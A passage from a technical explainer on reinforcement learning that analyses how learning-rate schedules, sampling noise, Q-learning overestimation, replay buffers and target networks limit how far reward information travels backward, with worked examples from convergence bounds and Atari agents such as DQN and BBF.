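Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Learning Rates for Q-learning*, found this difference for Q-learning in general. They call 1/k a linear learning rate and 1/k^ω, with ω between 1/2 and 1, a polynomial one. They proved that the time to converge is polynomial in the discount horizon 1/(1−γ) with the polynomial rate, while their bound for the linear rate is exponential in it. They also constructed a simple example in which the linear rate does take exponential time, so a better proof could not remove the exponential from the bound.

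The sum rule shows where both results come from, leaving sampling noise aside. Write S for the sum of the step sizes. Since each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most 1 − αⱼ(1−γ), the error after k sweeps is at most about e^(−(1−γ)S) times the initial one. Reducing it to a fraction ε therefore takes S = ln(1/ε)/(1−γ). Under the two schedules, the number of sweeps is roughly

- (1/ε)^(1/(1−γ)) for 1/k, which is exponential in the discount horizon
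- [(1−ω) ln(1/ε)/(1−γ)]^(1/(1−ω)) for 1/k^ω, which is a power of it

The expression for 1/k is the chain result in another form. When γ is near 1, ln(1/ε)/(1−γ) is also the distance d at which discounting reduces a reward to a fraction ε of its size, so eᵈ is (1/ε)^(1/(1−γ)). The reach has to extend to d to include every reward that discounting leaves above that fraction.

Even a single state can produce the slow case. Suppose the state always leads back to itself with a reward of 0, its estimated value starts at 1, and γ = 0.9. The correct value is 0, and each update multiplies the estimate by 1 − 0.1α. Reducing the estimate to 0.1 takes about 230 updates with a constant α of 0.1, about 5,000 with α = 1/k^0.8, and about five billion with α = 1/k.

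Szepesvári (1997), in *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning*, showed that in the long run the error shrinks at least as fast as a constant times 1/t^(R(1−γ)), provided the exponent R(1−γ) is below one half. R is the frequency of the rarest state-action pair divided by that of the most common one. If all pairs occur equally often, R is 1 and the exponent is 1−γ, the same as in the one-state loop. At γ = 0.99, reducing the bound tenfold then takes 10¹⁰⁰ times as many updates, and it takes even more if some pairs occur less often than others.

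Some sample bounds for Q-learning grow much faster with the horizon than others. Weissmann, Aach and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning*, quote an early bound that grows like the number of state-action pairs raised to the power 2 ln(1/ε)/(1−γ). For 52 pairs, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, that factor is about 10⁷⁹. Their own bound, for a variant of Q-learning with better-chosen schedules, grows only as 1/(1−γ)⁵. *Stochastic approximation with cone-contractive operators* (2019) also gives finite-time bounds under both kinds of decay, for the synchronous form of Q-learning, which updates every pair at once.

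Stretching the time scale of the linear schedule removes most of the problem. With αₖ = 1/(1 + (1−γ)k), the step size stays near 1 for a good part of the first 1/(1−γ) sweeps, then begins to fall like 1/k. The step sizes sum to about ln(1 + (1−γ)k)/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, the reach is 100 steps after about 170 sweeps and 460 steps, where a reward is discounted to 1% of its size, after about 9,900. The plain 1/k schedule would need around 10²⁰⁰ sweeps to reach 460 steps. In a grid world with 52 state-action pairs, Weissmann and colleagues use a stretched rate of this kind, 1/(1 + k/104), where k counts single updates and restarts at intervals.

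The number of sweeps needed therefore grows exponentially with the horizon only for one family of step-size schedules. Estimating the reach of a trained value function requires adding up the step sizes in its schedule, because an estimate based on the number of sweeps alone could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. If the method visits states unevenly, the sum has to be computed separately for each state, over the updates that state received.

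### Does a long delay take exponentially many updates?

*RUDDER* makes the stronger claim that even with a fixed step size, the number of updates TD learning needs grows exponentially with the length of the delay. If this were true, limited compute would severely restrict the horizon of a learned value function, because adding a few dozen steps to the delay could require more updates than any realistic compute budget allows.

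The claim relies on the earlier theorem about when reward information first reaches the state-action pair i steps before the last one. The theorem also shows that this first update is α^(i+1) times the reward. This agrees with the binomial formula, because the pair is at distance d = i + 1, and after d sweeps its estimate is a fraction αᵈ of the correct value, the probability that all d trials succeed.

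The theorem covers only this first update, however, and later ones are much larger. After k sweeps, there are many ways to choose which d of the k trials succeed, and their number grows very quickly with k. At distance 10 with α = 0.1, the share develops like this:

| Sweep | Share of the correct value at distance 10 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00000001% |
| 20 | 0.0007% |
| 50 | 2.5% |
| 100 | 55% |
| 150 | 94% |
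| 200 | over 99% |

Reaching half the correct value takes 97 sweeps, whereas it would take five billion if every update were as small as the first. The time to learn the value is proportional to the distance from the reward, even though the size of the first update shrinks exponentially with that distance.

Citing earlier work, *RUDDER* describes TD learning with a fixed step size as "superquadratic" when the agent always follows the same sequence of states, and makes the exponential claim only for random sequences. The binomial formula gives about d/α episodes for a fixed sequence. Each episode updates all d states, for a total of about d²/α updates, which is quadratic in d. The two figures may differ partly because they count different things or require different accuracy, but neither is exponential.

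The theorem's argument uses the factor αᵈ, which is just as small on a fixed path, so it doesn't depend on branching. Randomness could separately make the number of visits needed grow exponentially with the delay in some environments. If every step branches into new states that never merge again, the number of states doubles or triples with each step of delay, and each state needs its own visits.

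The paper's own experiments provide a further check. In a task called The Choice, the agent's first action determines which of two groups of states it will move through at random for the rest of the episode. The reward comes only at the end and depends on how often the agent visited certain states, plus a bonus if the first action was the right one. The paper's results table gives the number of episodes each method needed to solve the task, averaged over 100 trials. (Its caption mentions a grid world, but the methods and the surrounding text match The Choice.) The table below compares the Q-learning figures with two curves, both drawn through the results at delays of 10 and 20.

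| Delay | Episodes needed by Q-learning | Power-law curve | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66,000 | 66,000 | 66,000 |
| 15 | 115,000 | 116,000 | 107,000 |
| 20 | 172,000 | 172,000 | 172,000 |
| 30 | 306,000 | 300,000 | 445,000 |
| 40 | 467,000 | 445,000 | 1,155,000 |

The power law fits far better than exponential growth. Its exponent is about 1.4, so doubling the delay multiplies the number of episodes by about 2.6 or 2.7. Exponential growth would multiply the number by the same factor for every ten steps added, but the factor falls from 2.6 between delays of 10 and 20 to 1.5 between 30 and 40. *RUDDER* nevertheless cites this task as support for its theorem and describes its own method as exponentially faster than Q-learning. Its method needed about 3,000 to 4,000 episodes at delays from 10 to 35, with no clear trend. Its large advantage over Q-learning therefore grew by the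 same power law, from about 19-fold at a delay of 10 to about 100-fold at 35.

The Q-learning in this experiment used eligibility traces, so these figures don't test one-step learning alone. A trace passes part of each TD error directly to states visited earlier in the episode. That part shrinks by a factor of γλ for each step back, where λ is between 0 and 1. *RUDDER* counts this shrinkage as a second reason that learning is exponentially slow. On a fixed path, though, traces only help. At λ = 0.9, each success in the binomial picture carries reward information back ten steps on average instead of one. The version in the experiment cuts the trace whenever the agent explores, which removes some of that benefit.

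In a second task, Trace-Back, the number of episodes needed grows more steeply with delay. The agent must accept a loss of 50 on its second move to gain 150 at the end of the episode. Q-learning with traces needed about 44,000 episodes at a delay of 10 and 187,000 at a delay of 20, an exponent of about 2.1. SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning that bootstraps from the action the agent actually takes next, needed 48,000 and 273,000 at the same delays. At a delay of 25 it needed 454,000, fewer than the roughly 650,000 predicted by an exponential curve through those two points. Part of the growth probably comes from the environment, because the sides of the grid grew in proportion to the delay, so doubling the delay gave the agent four times as many squares to learn about.

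The binomial formula predicts the right kind of growth but far too few episodes. At a step size of 0.1, it predicts about 100 episodes for a delay of 10, but Q-learning took 66,000 on The Choice. The chain has no random transitions and only one state at each distance. In The Choice, the final reward varies with the agent's random path, so the agent has to estimate values accurately enough to detect a bonus within that variation.

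## Correcting for random transitions and limited samples

Random outcomes slow one-step learning, and the sweep count doesn't account for this. Each sampled target contains noise, which later updates carry backward along with the reward information. A longer horizon requires a smaller step size to average out the noise.

*Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2021) studies a small environment where the effect is easy to calculate. In one state, the agent receives a reward of 1 at each step, then stays there with probability p = (4γ − 1)/(3γ) and otherwise moves to a dead state that never gives a reward. At γ = 0.99, it moves to the dead state about once every 297 steps, and the first state's true value is 1/(1 − γp) = 75.

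Once the estimate is right, nearly every sampled target is 75.25, but about one in 297 is 1, so the targets have a standard deviation of 4.3. If the targets were independent, a small step size α would give the estimate a variance about α/2 times that of the targets. But each target depends on the current estimate, and an error of 1 in the estimate raises the next target by 0.987 on average. Errors therefore fade slowly and accumulate, which makes the variance of the estimate about 75 times larger than it would be with independent targets. Keeping the estimate's standard deviation down to 1 requires a step size of about 1/700.

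At γ = 0.999 the true value is 750, the agent falls once in about 3,000 steps, and the step size has to be about 1/70,000. Reward information also has to travel ten times as far. The number of sweeps is roughly the distance divided by the step size, so it grows by a factor of about 10 × 100 = 1,000.

### Where the third power comes from

The same growth appears in general. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return can exceed the discount horizon H = 1/(1−γ). Let σ be the typical standard deviation of the next state's value. The deviations from the expected value at successive steps are uncorrelated, so their variances add, and over H steps they give the return a standard deviation of about σ√H. This can't be much more than H, so σ is at most about √H.

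With N samples per state, the average target in each state is off by about σ/√N, or √(H/N). In the worst case, these errors all have the same sign along a path of H steps and add up to H√(H/N). Keeping the total error to at most ε therefore takes about H³/ε² samples per state.

The argument depends on the fact that large surprises can't occur at every step. Chen and colleagues first give a proof that ignores this and allows each surprise to be as large as the horizon H. It gives H⁴/ε², which is too large by a factor of H.

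### The bounds for TD learning and Q-learning

Li and colleagues proved the exact rates, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions in each state and ε the largest error allowed in any estimate. In each iteration, a simulator draws one fresh next state for every state (or for every state-action pair), so an iteration is one sweep. With a suitable step size, the total number of samples that suffices with high probability is on the order of

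- S/((1−γ)³ε²) for TD learning
- SA/((1−γ)⁴ε²) for Q-learning with at least two actions

Pananjady and Wainwright had earlier proved that no method can guarantee the same accuracy as TD in every environment with fewer samples. For learning the best policy's values, the corresponding minimum is SA/((1−γ)³ε²) samples, and Q-learning needs more than this by a factor of the horizon, 1/(1−γ).

Li and colleagues proved these guarantees for errors ε of at most 1. Chen and colleagues extended them to errors as large as 1/(1−γ), the largest value possible. The allowed error can therefore be set to a fixed share c of 1/(1−γ), and the rates become S/((1−γ)c²) for TD learning and SA/((1−γ)²c²) for Q-learning.

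| Sweeps needed, leaving out constants and logarithms in the sampled cases | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration, error at most 1% of the largest value | 458 | 4,603 | 10 |
| TD learning, error at most 1 | 10⁶ | 10⁹ | 1,000 |
| TD learning, error at most 1% of 1/(1−γ) | 10⁶ | 10⁷ | 10 |
| Q-learning, error at most 1 | 10⁸ | 10¹² | 10,000 |
| Q-learning, error at most 1% of 1/(1−γ) | 10⁸ | 10¹⁰ | 100 |

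Only the last column can be read literally, because the missing constants could be large. It shows that the accuracy target matters a great deal, because an error of 1 is 1% of the largest possible value at γ = 0.99 but only 0.1% at γ = 0.999. Reach, which measures whether a state holds half its correct value, is closer to this relative measure of error. By the relative measure, noise greatly increases the number of samples TD learning needs at every horizon, but that number grows no faster with the horizon than the sweep count does. For Q-learning, the bound still grows with the square of the horizon.

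### Overestimation

Q-learning's extra factor comes from taking a maximum over noisy estimates. If two actions are equally good and each estimate is right on average, the larger estimate is still too high on average, because it is the one with the more positive error. Q-learning uses that larger estimate in its targets.

The environment that Li and colleagues used to prove the lower bound has four states:

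| State | Actions | What happens | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Stays forever, reward 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2, identical | Reward 1, stays with probability p, otherwise moves to state 0 | 0.75/(1−γ) |
| 2 | 1 | Reward 1, stays with probability p, otherwise moves to state 0 | 0.75/(1−γ) |
| 3 | 1 | Stays forever, reward 1 | 1/(1−γ) |

State 2 is the one described above. State 1 differs only in having a second action identical to the first. At γ = 0.99 and a step size of 1/700, the two estimates in state 1 usually differ by a small amount, and the larger one is on average about 0.065 above their mean. Both actions bootstrap from the larger estimate, so this excess enters every target and raises both estimates, which raises the next targets in turn. The overestimate settles at about 75 × 0.065, or nearly 5. In state 2, the same step size leaves errors of about 1 in either direction, with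 no bias.

At γ = 0.999 and a step size of 1/70,000, the excess is about 15. Reducing it to 1 requires a step size of roughly 1/17,000 at γ = 0.99 and 1/17,000,000 at γ = 0.999. Between these two values of γ, the step size must shrink by a factor of 1,000 and the distance grows tenfold, which together give the factor of 10,000 in the table.

The proof divides the possible constant step sizes into three ranges and shows that none avoids the problem. Suppose the run has T iterations. If the step size is below 1/((1−γ)T), the step sizes add up to less than one discount horizon, and the estimate for state 2 is still too low by at least a tenth of 1/(1−γ). This is another form of the sum rule for reach. If the step size is above 1/((1−γ)²T), the estimate for state 2 fluctuates too much. Between these limits, either state 1 is overestimated or the starting error is still large. In the second case,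 the error appears in the estimate for state 3, which has no noise and can be wrong only because it hasn't finished rising. The proof also covers step sizes of the form 1/(1 + c(1−γ)t), for any c > 0.

Underestimation is a smaller problem than overestimation. Chen and colleagues compare Q-learning with a TD learner that uses the same samples but always follows the best policy. Because Q-learning takes a maximum, its estimates should never fall below the TD learner's, so it can underestimate by no more than the TD learner can. The bound on overestimation is larger by a factor of about 1/√(1−γ), or 10 at γ = 0.99.

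Overestimation affects choices when some options are inflated more than others. An agent that could choose between states 1 and 2 would tend to prefer state 1, although both are worth the same. Overestimation also makes reach harder to measure, because an inflated value, like a high starting value, can pass the half-value test without containing much information about distant rewards.

### What models and variance reduction recover

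A model-based method counts how often each action led to each next state, treats these frequencies as the true probabilities and runs value iteration on them. Chen and colleagues show that this method achieves the best possible rate, SA/((1−γ)³ε²), over the full range of accuracies.

Using all the samples in every backup reduces the noise in the estimates, though the method still takes a maximum over them. A Q-learning estimate, by contrast, mostly reflects the last 1/α targets. Reward information needs about H/α sweeps to cross the horizon, so at the end of a run of that length, each estimate rests on only about 1/H of the samples. This does little harm in TD learning, because errors from different parts of the run are as often positive as negative and largely cancel as they travel backward. In Q-learning, the maximum biases the errors upward throughout the run, so this bias doesn't cancel.

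The model needs more memory, up to S × S × A probabilities instead of S × A values. It reduces the number of samples needed but not the number of sweeps, because value iteration on the model still needs one sweep for each step that reward information moves backward.

Variance-reduced Q-learning gets the same rate without storing a model, at least for errors no larger than 1. It holds a reference estimate fixed for a while, averages many samples to estimate its backup accurately, and then uses individual samples only to estimate how far the current estimate's backup differs from that of the reference. This difference is small when the two estimates are close, so it contributes little noise. Double Q-learning, which uses one estimate to choose the action and another to evaluate it, has no such guarantee. Li and colleagues say it is unclear whether it needs fewer samples than plain Q-learning.

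### Rarely visited states

All of these bounds assume a simulator that can produce a sample from any state on request. An agent that learns from its own experience gets samples only from the states it visits, and some state-action pairs may hardly ever occur. One such pair can delay the spread of reward information to all the earlier states that lead to the reward through it.

Suppose two rooms are joined by a door, with a reward in the second room. The agent starts some episodes in each room, so it gets plenty of experience in both, but it goes through the door only once in 100,000 steps. The route from a distant corner of the first room to the reward has 20 transitions, including the door, and the agent makes each of the other 19 about once in 100 steps. At α = 0.1, a state-action pair needs about ten updates to pass reward information on. Carrying that information back along the whole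 route therefore takes about 19,000 steps for the 19 ordinary pairs and about a million for the door.

For most of that time, the values are accurate in the second room and near zero in the first. The value function's horizon appears to end at the door, and more experience inside either room does not extend it.

*Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2020) analyses learning from a single unbroken run of experience under a fixed exploration policy, and singles out two properties of that run. One is μ, the long-run share of steps that go to the least visited state-action pair. The other is the mixing time t, the number of steps after which the agent's position depends little on where it started. Li and colleagues later reduced the power of the horizon in the bound from five to four. The number of steps that suffices is now on the order of

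1/(μ(1−γ)⁴ε²) + t/(μ(1−γ))

If the agent visits all pairs equally often, 1/μ is SA and the first term is the same as with a simulator. If the rarest pair accounts for one step in a million, 1/μ is a million, even in an environment with only 50 pairs. The second term is the number of warm-up steps, which hardly depends on the accuracy required. The proof cuts the run into windows long enough for every pair to receive many visits, then compares each window with a number of full sweeps.

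The step size in this theorem is about 1/((1−γ)μT) for a run of T steps. The least visited pair receives about μT updates, so its step sizes add up to roughly one discount horizon, ignoring logarithmic factors. The sum rule therefore still applies, but to the least visited pair instead of the average one.

Exploration can make μ extremely small. In a corridor where one of two actions leads forward and the other leads back to the start, an agent that acts at random makes 20 correct moves in a row about once in a million attempts. Each extra step doubles the average number of attempts needed, so that number grows exponentially with distance. This growth comes from how rarely the agent reaches the end of the corridor, not from the backups.

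### Applying worst-case bounds to an ordinary task

An upper bound of this kind guarantees that a certain number of samples is enough for every entry in the table, in every environment. The lower bound for Q-learning shows that at least one environment needs that many. Neither bound gives the number needed for a particular task, which may be far smaller. For example, a deterministic chain has no noise, so a step size of 1 works.

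A lower bound for one algorithm also does not apply to the others. *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) presents a method where the number of episodes needed grows only logarithmically with episode length, when the total reward per episode is kept on a fixed scale. The method reduces the experience needed but takes a very large amount of computation, because it has to simulate every policy in a large set.

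For a particular task, comparing the noise in the estimates with the difference the agent has to detect is more useful. Suppose that in the earlier choice between an immediate reward of 1 and a reward of 10 on the twentieth step, the far reward is instead 100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. Its average is still 10, but its standard deviation is 30. With α = 0.1, the value of the last corridor state fluctuates by about 7 around its mean of 10. Each earlier state averages over many past values of the next state, which reduces the fluctuation, and discounting reduces it further. The far action's value therefore fluctuates by only about 0.9 around 3.77, so it usually stays above the near action's value of 1.

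With α = 0.5, reward information would cross the corridor in roughly 40 sweeps instead of 200. But the far action's value would fluctuate by about 2.4, and the agent would often go back to taking the near reward.

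## Correcting for target networks and replay in deep Q-learning

Deep Q-learning replaces the table of values with a neural network that takes a state and estimates the value of each action. Each gradient update adjusts the network's weights to move its estimates for a small batch of transitions closer to their targets. In 2015 researchers at DeepMind used this method to train an agent called the deep Q-network, or DQN, to play Atari video games. To keep learning stable, they stored past transitions in a replay buffer and computed targets with a target network, a copy of the value network that stays fixed for thousands of updates. Both devices delay the backward movement of reward information, and we can calculate the delays if we treat the network as a table.

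### Why DQN stores transitions and freezes its targets

An agent playing a game sees long runs of nearly identical screens. If it trained on each one as it arrived, the network would fit the current part of the game at the expense of the rest. DQN therefore saves each transition (s, a, r, s′) in the replay buffer and trains on random batches of 32, which also lets it use each transition several times. van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, point out that replay is close to planning, because a perfect model of the observed transitions would produce the same updates if the agent used it only from states it had already visited. Replay is therefore similar to running value iteration on the stored data, a few random states at a time.

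The target network addresses a different problem. States share the network's weights, so an update to one estimate also changes others, including the one used in its own target. van Hasselt and colleagues give an example with two states whose estimates are w and 2w, where w is the only weight. All rewards are 0, so the correct w is 0. At γ = 0.99, a transition from the first state to the second has a target of 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w. If w is positive, the update raises w, which also raises the target. If the agent trains on the first state often enough relative to how often transitions lead there, w grows without limit.

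With a target network, the tabular Q-learning rule becomes

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ maxₐ′ Q⁻(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where Q⁻ is the copy, which the agent replaces with the current Q every K updates. In the two-state example, w can now rise to at most 1.98 times its copied value before the next replacement. This slows the growth and gives updates at the second state time to pull w back down, but it doesn't rule out divergence.

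### One step back per copy

If all values start at zero, Q⁻ is zero throughout the first period (the time between two copies), so each target contains only the immediate reward. In the second period, Q⁻ contains what the agent learned in the first, so targets can reflect rewards two steps away. By induction, after n periods no reward more than n steps away has affected any estimate. This holds for any step size, any number of updates per period and any order of updates. The reach therefore can't exceed the number of copies, including the initial one.

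The reach can be shorter than this if a period is too short for the values to catch up with their targets. On the deterministic chain, suppose each state gets m updates per period with step size α. Since the target is fixed within a period, these updates close a fraction β = 1 − (1 − α)ᵐ of the gap. Each period therefore acts like one sweep with step size β, and the reach after n periods is about βn. The table shows the effect of longer periods on 1,000 sweeps at α = 0.1.

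| Sweeps per period | Copies | Fraction of the gap closed per period | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 65% | 65 |
| 50 | 20 | 99% | 20 |
| 100 | 10 | over 99% | 10 |

Freezing the target never extends the reach, because β is at most mα, and it shortens the reach only slightly while mα is well below 1. Once a period is long enough for the values to match their targets, the reach equals the number of copies, and further updates in that period can only average out noise.

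### Targets that move a little at every update

Many later agents use a target network that changes gradually. After each gradient update, they set

Q⁻ ← (1 − τ)Q⁻ + τQ

where the rate τ is a small number, often 0.005. To find the greatest possible reach, assume that Q matches its targets exactly after every update. On the chain, Q at distance d then equals γ times Q⁻ at distance d − 1. If qₖ(d) is the share of the correct value that the target network holds after k updates,

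qₖ(d) = (1 − τ)qₖ₋₁(d) + τqₖ₋₁(d − 1)

Here τ acts as the step size, so after k updates the target network's reach is about τk steps, and the value network's is one step longer. One million updates at τ = 0.005 allow a reach of about 5,000 steps.

This limit is less strict than the copy count, because every update carries a tiny part of each value backward. But the cutoff is still sharp at this distance, with a standard deviation of about 71 steps. A state 4,800 steps from the reward has 99.8% of its correct value, and a state 5,200 steps away has 0.2%. A moving average with rate τ carries reward information as far as a copy every 1/τ updates, so τ = 0.005 has the same reach as copying every 200 updates.

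If Q also approaches its targets gradually, with step size α, the two delays add, and each step back takes an average of 1/α + 1/τ − 1 updates. We subtract 1 because a change in Q can enter the target network on the same update. The slower of the two processes accounts for most of the delay. With α = 0.1 and τ = 0.005, each step back takes 209 updates, so a million updates give a reach of about 4,800 steps.

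### The 2015 Atari agent

DQN trained on each game for 200 million frames. It chose an action every four frames and made one gradient update every four actions, for a total of 50 million agent steps and 12.5 million updates. Its hyperparameter table sets the target period to 10,000 gradient updates, so DQN copied the target network about 1,250 times, and reward information could travel back at most about 1,250 steps. The table sets γ to 0.99, which gives a discount horizon of 100 steps. At 15 agent steps per second, these distances correspond to about 83 seconds and 7 seconds of play.

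| Updates | Share of the run | Copies | Discounted weight of the nearest reward out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.8% | 10 | 90% |
| 500,000 | 4% | 50 | 61% |
| 1,000,000 | 8% | 100 | 37% |
| 5,000,000 | 40% | 500 | 0.7% |
| 12,500,000 | 100% | 1,250 | 0.0004% |

For the first million updates, the copy count limits the horizon more than the discount does. After that, the discount gradually becomes the main limit. By five million updates, the rewards that the copy count still excludes are so heavily discounted that they would hardly have affected the values.

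The calculation depends on the unit of the target period, which varies between papers. For Rainbow, a successor to DQN, *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (2021) gives a period of 32,000 frames, while van Hasselt and colleagues give 2,000 updates. These figures agree if each agent step takes four frames and the agent updates every four steps. If a program counted DQN's period of 10,000 in agent steps instead of updates, it would make 5,000 copies over the run, and the number of copies would pass the discount horizon after 2% of the run.

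### Waiting for the right transition

The copy count assumes that the agent updates every state in every period. This may be far from true with uniform replay, where every stored transition is equally likely to be drawn. Reward information moves from distance d − 1 to distance d only when the agent draws a transition that connects the two. If only one of the N transitions in the buffer does so, the agent needs N draws on average to find it.

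Suppose a buffer of 1,000 transitions includes a single pass through a 20-step corridor with a reward at the end. With α = 1 and no target network, the reward information takes an average of 20,000 uniform draws to reach the start of the corridor, and only 20 of those draws move it. If we count N draws from a buffer of N transitions as one sweep, uniform replay moves reward information at the same average speed as value iteration, one step per sweep. With a smaller step size, the average estimate follows the binomial formula with a success probability of α/N per draw, so the reach is again about α times the number of sweeps. Prioritised replay and replay in reverse order can reduce the number of draws needed.

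A target network adds its own delay. In one period of K updates, each using a batch of B transitions from a buffer of N, a particular transition is sampled at least once with a probability of about 1 − e^(−KB/N). For DQN, K is 10,000, B is 32 and N is one million once the buffer is full, so the probability is about 27%. If each transition were the only one of its kind, the reach at the end of training would be about 350 steps instead of 1,250, even with α = 1, and it would pass the discount horizon after about 27% of the run instead of 8%. With α = 0.1, the reach would end at about 40 steps, so the discount would never become the tighter limit.

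These lower figures are rough because a network has no exact equivalent of a tabular step size. They are also too low where situations repeat, because a state-action pair that appears ten times in the buffer comes up ten times as often as one that appears once.

DQN's replay buffer also discards old transitions. It holds the last million agent steps, so each transition stays for 250,000 updates, or 25 target-network periods, and is sampled about eight times. If the agent follows a path only once, reward information can move back along it at most about 25 steps before the transitions are discarded, and only about seven on average with α = 1. It can move further only if the agent revisits the same states or the network generalises between similar screens, and generalisation can carry value past all of these limits.

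Uniform replay can reduce the reach even more when the target moves quickly. At τ = 0.005 the target's delay is 200 updates, so a million updates allow a reach of 5,000 steps in principle. But if the agent draws batches of 256 from a million distinct transitions, it samples each one only about once in 3,900 updates, and the reach falls to about 240 steps, again with α = 1.

### Agents limited to 100,000 steps

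The Atari 100K benchmark allows an agent 100,000 steps in each game, or about two hours of play. With one-step targets and DQN's settings, an agent would copy its weights to the target network about twice in that time. Designers of agents for this benchmark have made several changes that raise the limit on how far back reward information can travel, whether or not that was their aim.

Longer returns can extend the reach. An n-step target adds up n observed rewards and bootstraps from the state n steps later, so each copy can move reward information back by n steps. The limit on reach becomes n times the number of copies. The usual Rainbow settings have n = 3, one update every four steps and no training during the first 20,000 steps. A run that stops at 100,000 steps therefore makes 20,000 updates and 10 copies, which limits the reach to 30 steps.

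van Hasselt and colleagues adapted Rainbow to the benchmark by increasing n to 20, updating at every step and starting training after 1,600 steps. They left the target period at 2,000 updates and γ at 0.99. Their version makes about 49 copies, so its limit is 980 steps, and it performed better than Rainbow with the usual settings.

Their further experiments suggest that the copy count was only part of the reason. The agent did much worse with n = 5 than with n = 20, even though its limit of about 245 steps was still well above the discount horizon. The difference between n = 10 and n = 20 was not statistically significant, with five runs of each. One possible explanation for the poor result at n = 5 is that the values moved only part of the way to their targets in each period. Longer returns also help with that, because they cover the same distance in fewer bootstraps.

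Going back to one update every four steps hurt performance even more than reducing n to 5. When the researchers also made the batches four times as large, the agent trained on as many stored transitions as before but made only a quarter as many updates and copies, and it still scored significantly lower. The number of transitions sampled therefore doesn't alone explain how well these agents learned. Because updates and copies changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

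*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent called BBF that makes eight updates per step, or about 800,000 in total. Every 40,000 updates, it resets the last layers of its network to random weights and moves the weights of the earlier layers halfway towards random values. These resets reduce overfitting but also erase much of the value function, so a count of how far reward information has travelled should start at the last reset.

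BBF's target network is a moving average. If τ is 0.005, 40,000 updates allow about 200 bootstraps. After each reset, n falls from 10 to 3 over the first 10,000 updates, during which reward information can travel back about 290 steps. The remaining 30,000 updates, with n = 3, add about 450 steps. On the same schedule, γ rises from 0.97 to 0.997, so the discount horizon grows from 33 steps to 333. With one-step returns, reward information could travel back only about 200 steps, which is less than the final discount horizon.

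| Agent on Atari 100K | Updates counted | Copies, or τ × updates | Return length | Limit on reach | Discount horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow, usual settings | 20,000 | 10 | 3 | 30 | 100 |
| Data-efficient Rainbow | 98,400 | 49 | 20 | 980 | 100 |
| BBF, from one reset to the next, if τ = 0.005 | 40,000 | 200 | 10 falling to 3 | 740 | 333 |

Schwarzer and colleagues chose this schedule because longer returns make values converge faster but leave a larger final error. Starting with long returns and a low γ, then shortening the returns and raising γ, worked better than keeping either fixed. The low initial γ also gives information about distant rewards time to arrive before the agent needs it.

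Some earlier agents for the benchmark had no target network because their designers thought it unnecessary, or even harmful, when data was scarce. Schwarzer and colleagues found that a target network was critical for BBF, which has a much larger network, at both of the update rates they compared. Removing the target network would remove its delay and let reward information reach further back, but that doesn't help if the values become unstable.

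### Should the period grow during training?

A long period lets the agent estimate each sweep accurately but leaves time for fewer sweeps. Weissmann and colleagues analyse this trade-off for tabular Q-learning by treating training as two nested loops. The outer loop is value iteration, with one approximate sweep per copy. The inner loop estimates the result of that sweep from K sampled updates. Let Eₙ be the largest value error at the start of period n, and let ηₙ be the expected error in the inner loop's estimate of the sweep. Then, on average,

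Eₙ₊₁ ≤ γEₙ + ηₙ

The first term comes from the contraction that makes value iteration converge. The second term falls roughly as 1/√K. Early in training, Eₙ is large, so even a rough sweep reduces it. Later, ηₙ becomes the main obstacle, and only longer periods can reduce it.

A fixed period has to be long enough for the final sweeps, so it makes the early ones more accurate than they need to be. An error in an early sweep matters less in the end because each later sweep shrinks it by a factor of about γ. If there are N periods and period j, counting from 0, has length Kⱼ, its contribution to the final error is roughly proportional to γ^(N−1−j)/√Kⱼ. The total length needed to reach a given final error is smallest when each period is γ^(−2/3) times as long as the one before.

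Weissmann and colleagues prove bounds for both designs. Let ξ be the smallest probability with which the agent samples any state-action pair at a given step. For γ near 1, and leaving out constants, the number of samples that suffices for an expected error below ε is

- ln(1/((1−γ)ε))/(ξ²(1−γ)⁵ε²) with the best fixed period
- 1/(ξ²(1−γ)⁵ε²) with growing periods

The bounds differ only in the logarithm. According to the formulas behind them, the fixed period at γ = 0.99 takes about 1.7 times as many samples to reduce the error to 1% of its initial size and about 2.3 times as many to reduce it to 0.1%.

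If the period between copies grows, a run of a given length also makes fewer copies. At γ = 0.99, the period doubles about every 103 copies, so late in training, doubling the number of updates adds only about 100 steps to the limit on reach. A run as long as DQN's that started with a period of 10,000 updates would make about 330 copies instead of 1,250.

Discounting makes this loss fairly harmless. When the period has grown by a factor of g, the nearest reward out of reach has a discounted weight of g^(−3/2). For example, when the period is 100 times its original length, the rewards that the copy count excludes are discounted to at most 0.1% of their size.

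Weissmann and colleagues first tested a four-by-four GridWorld with random rewards. The best route takes seven steps, including the one that leaves the goal, so seven copies are enough to cover the distance. Noise makes the task difficult, because some squares give a reward of either 2.0 or −2.1 with equal probability. With a period of 1,000 updates, each of the 52 state-action pairs gets about 19 samples per period. This leaves an error of about 0.5 in the estimated reward of a noisy square, which is about as large as the correct value of the best first action, 0.46 at γ = 0.9.

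At γ = 0.7, the error fell quickly with short fixed periods but then levelled off, and it fell slowly with long ones. At γ = 0.9, fixed periods of 1,000 and 10,000 both levelled off at a large error, and only 100,000 brought it down to about 0.1. Growing periods gave the lowest final errors at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.95, a growing schedule that started at 1,000 could still end with a large error, while those that started at 10,000 or 100,000 did well.

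The second test used a neural network instead of a table on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing task. With short fixed target-update periods, the agent sometimes failed completely. With medium ones it learned quickly but stopped improving, and with long ones it learned slowly but succeeded. Lengthening the period during training made learning more stable, especially when the initial period was short. The researchers used plain gradient descent to stay close to their theory. Most deep Q-learning agents use the Adam optimiser instead, so the results may not apply to them.

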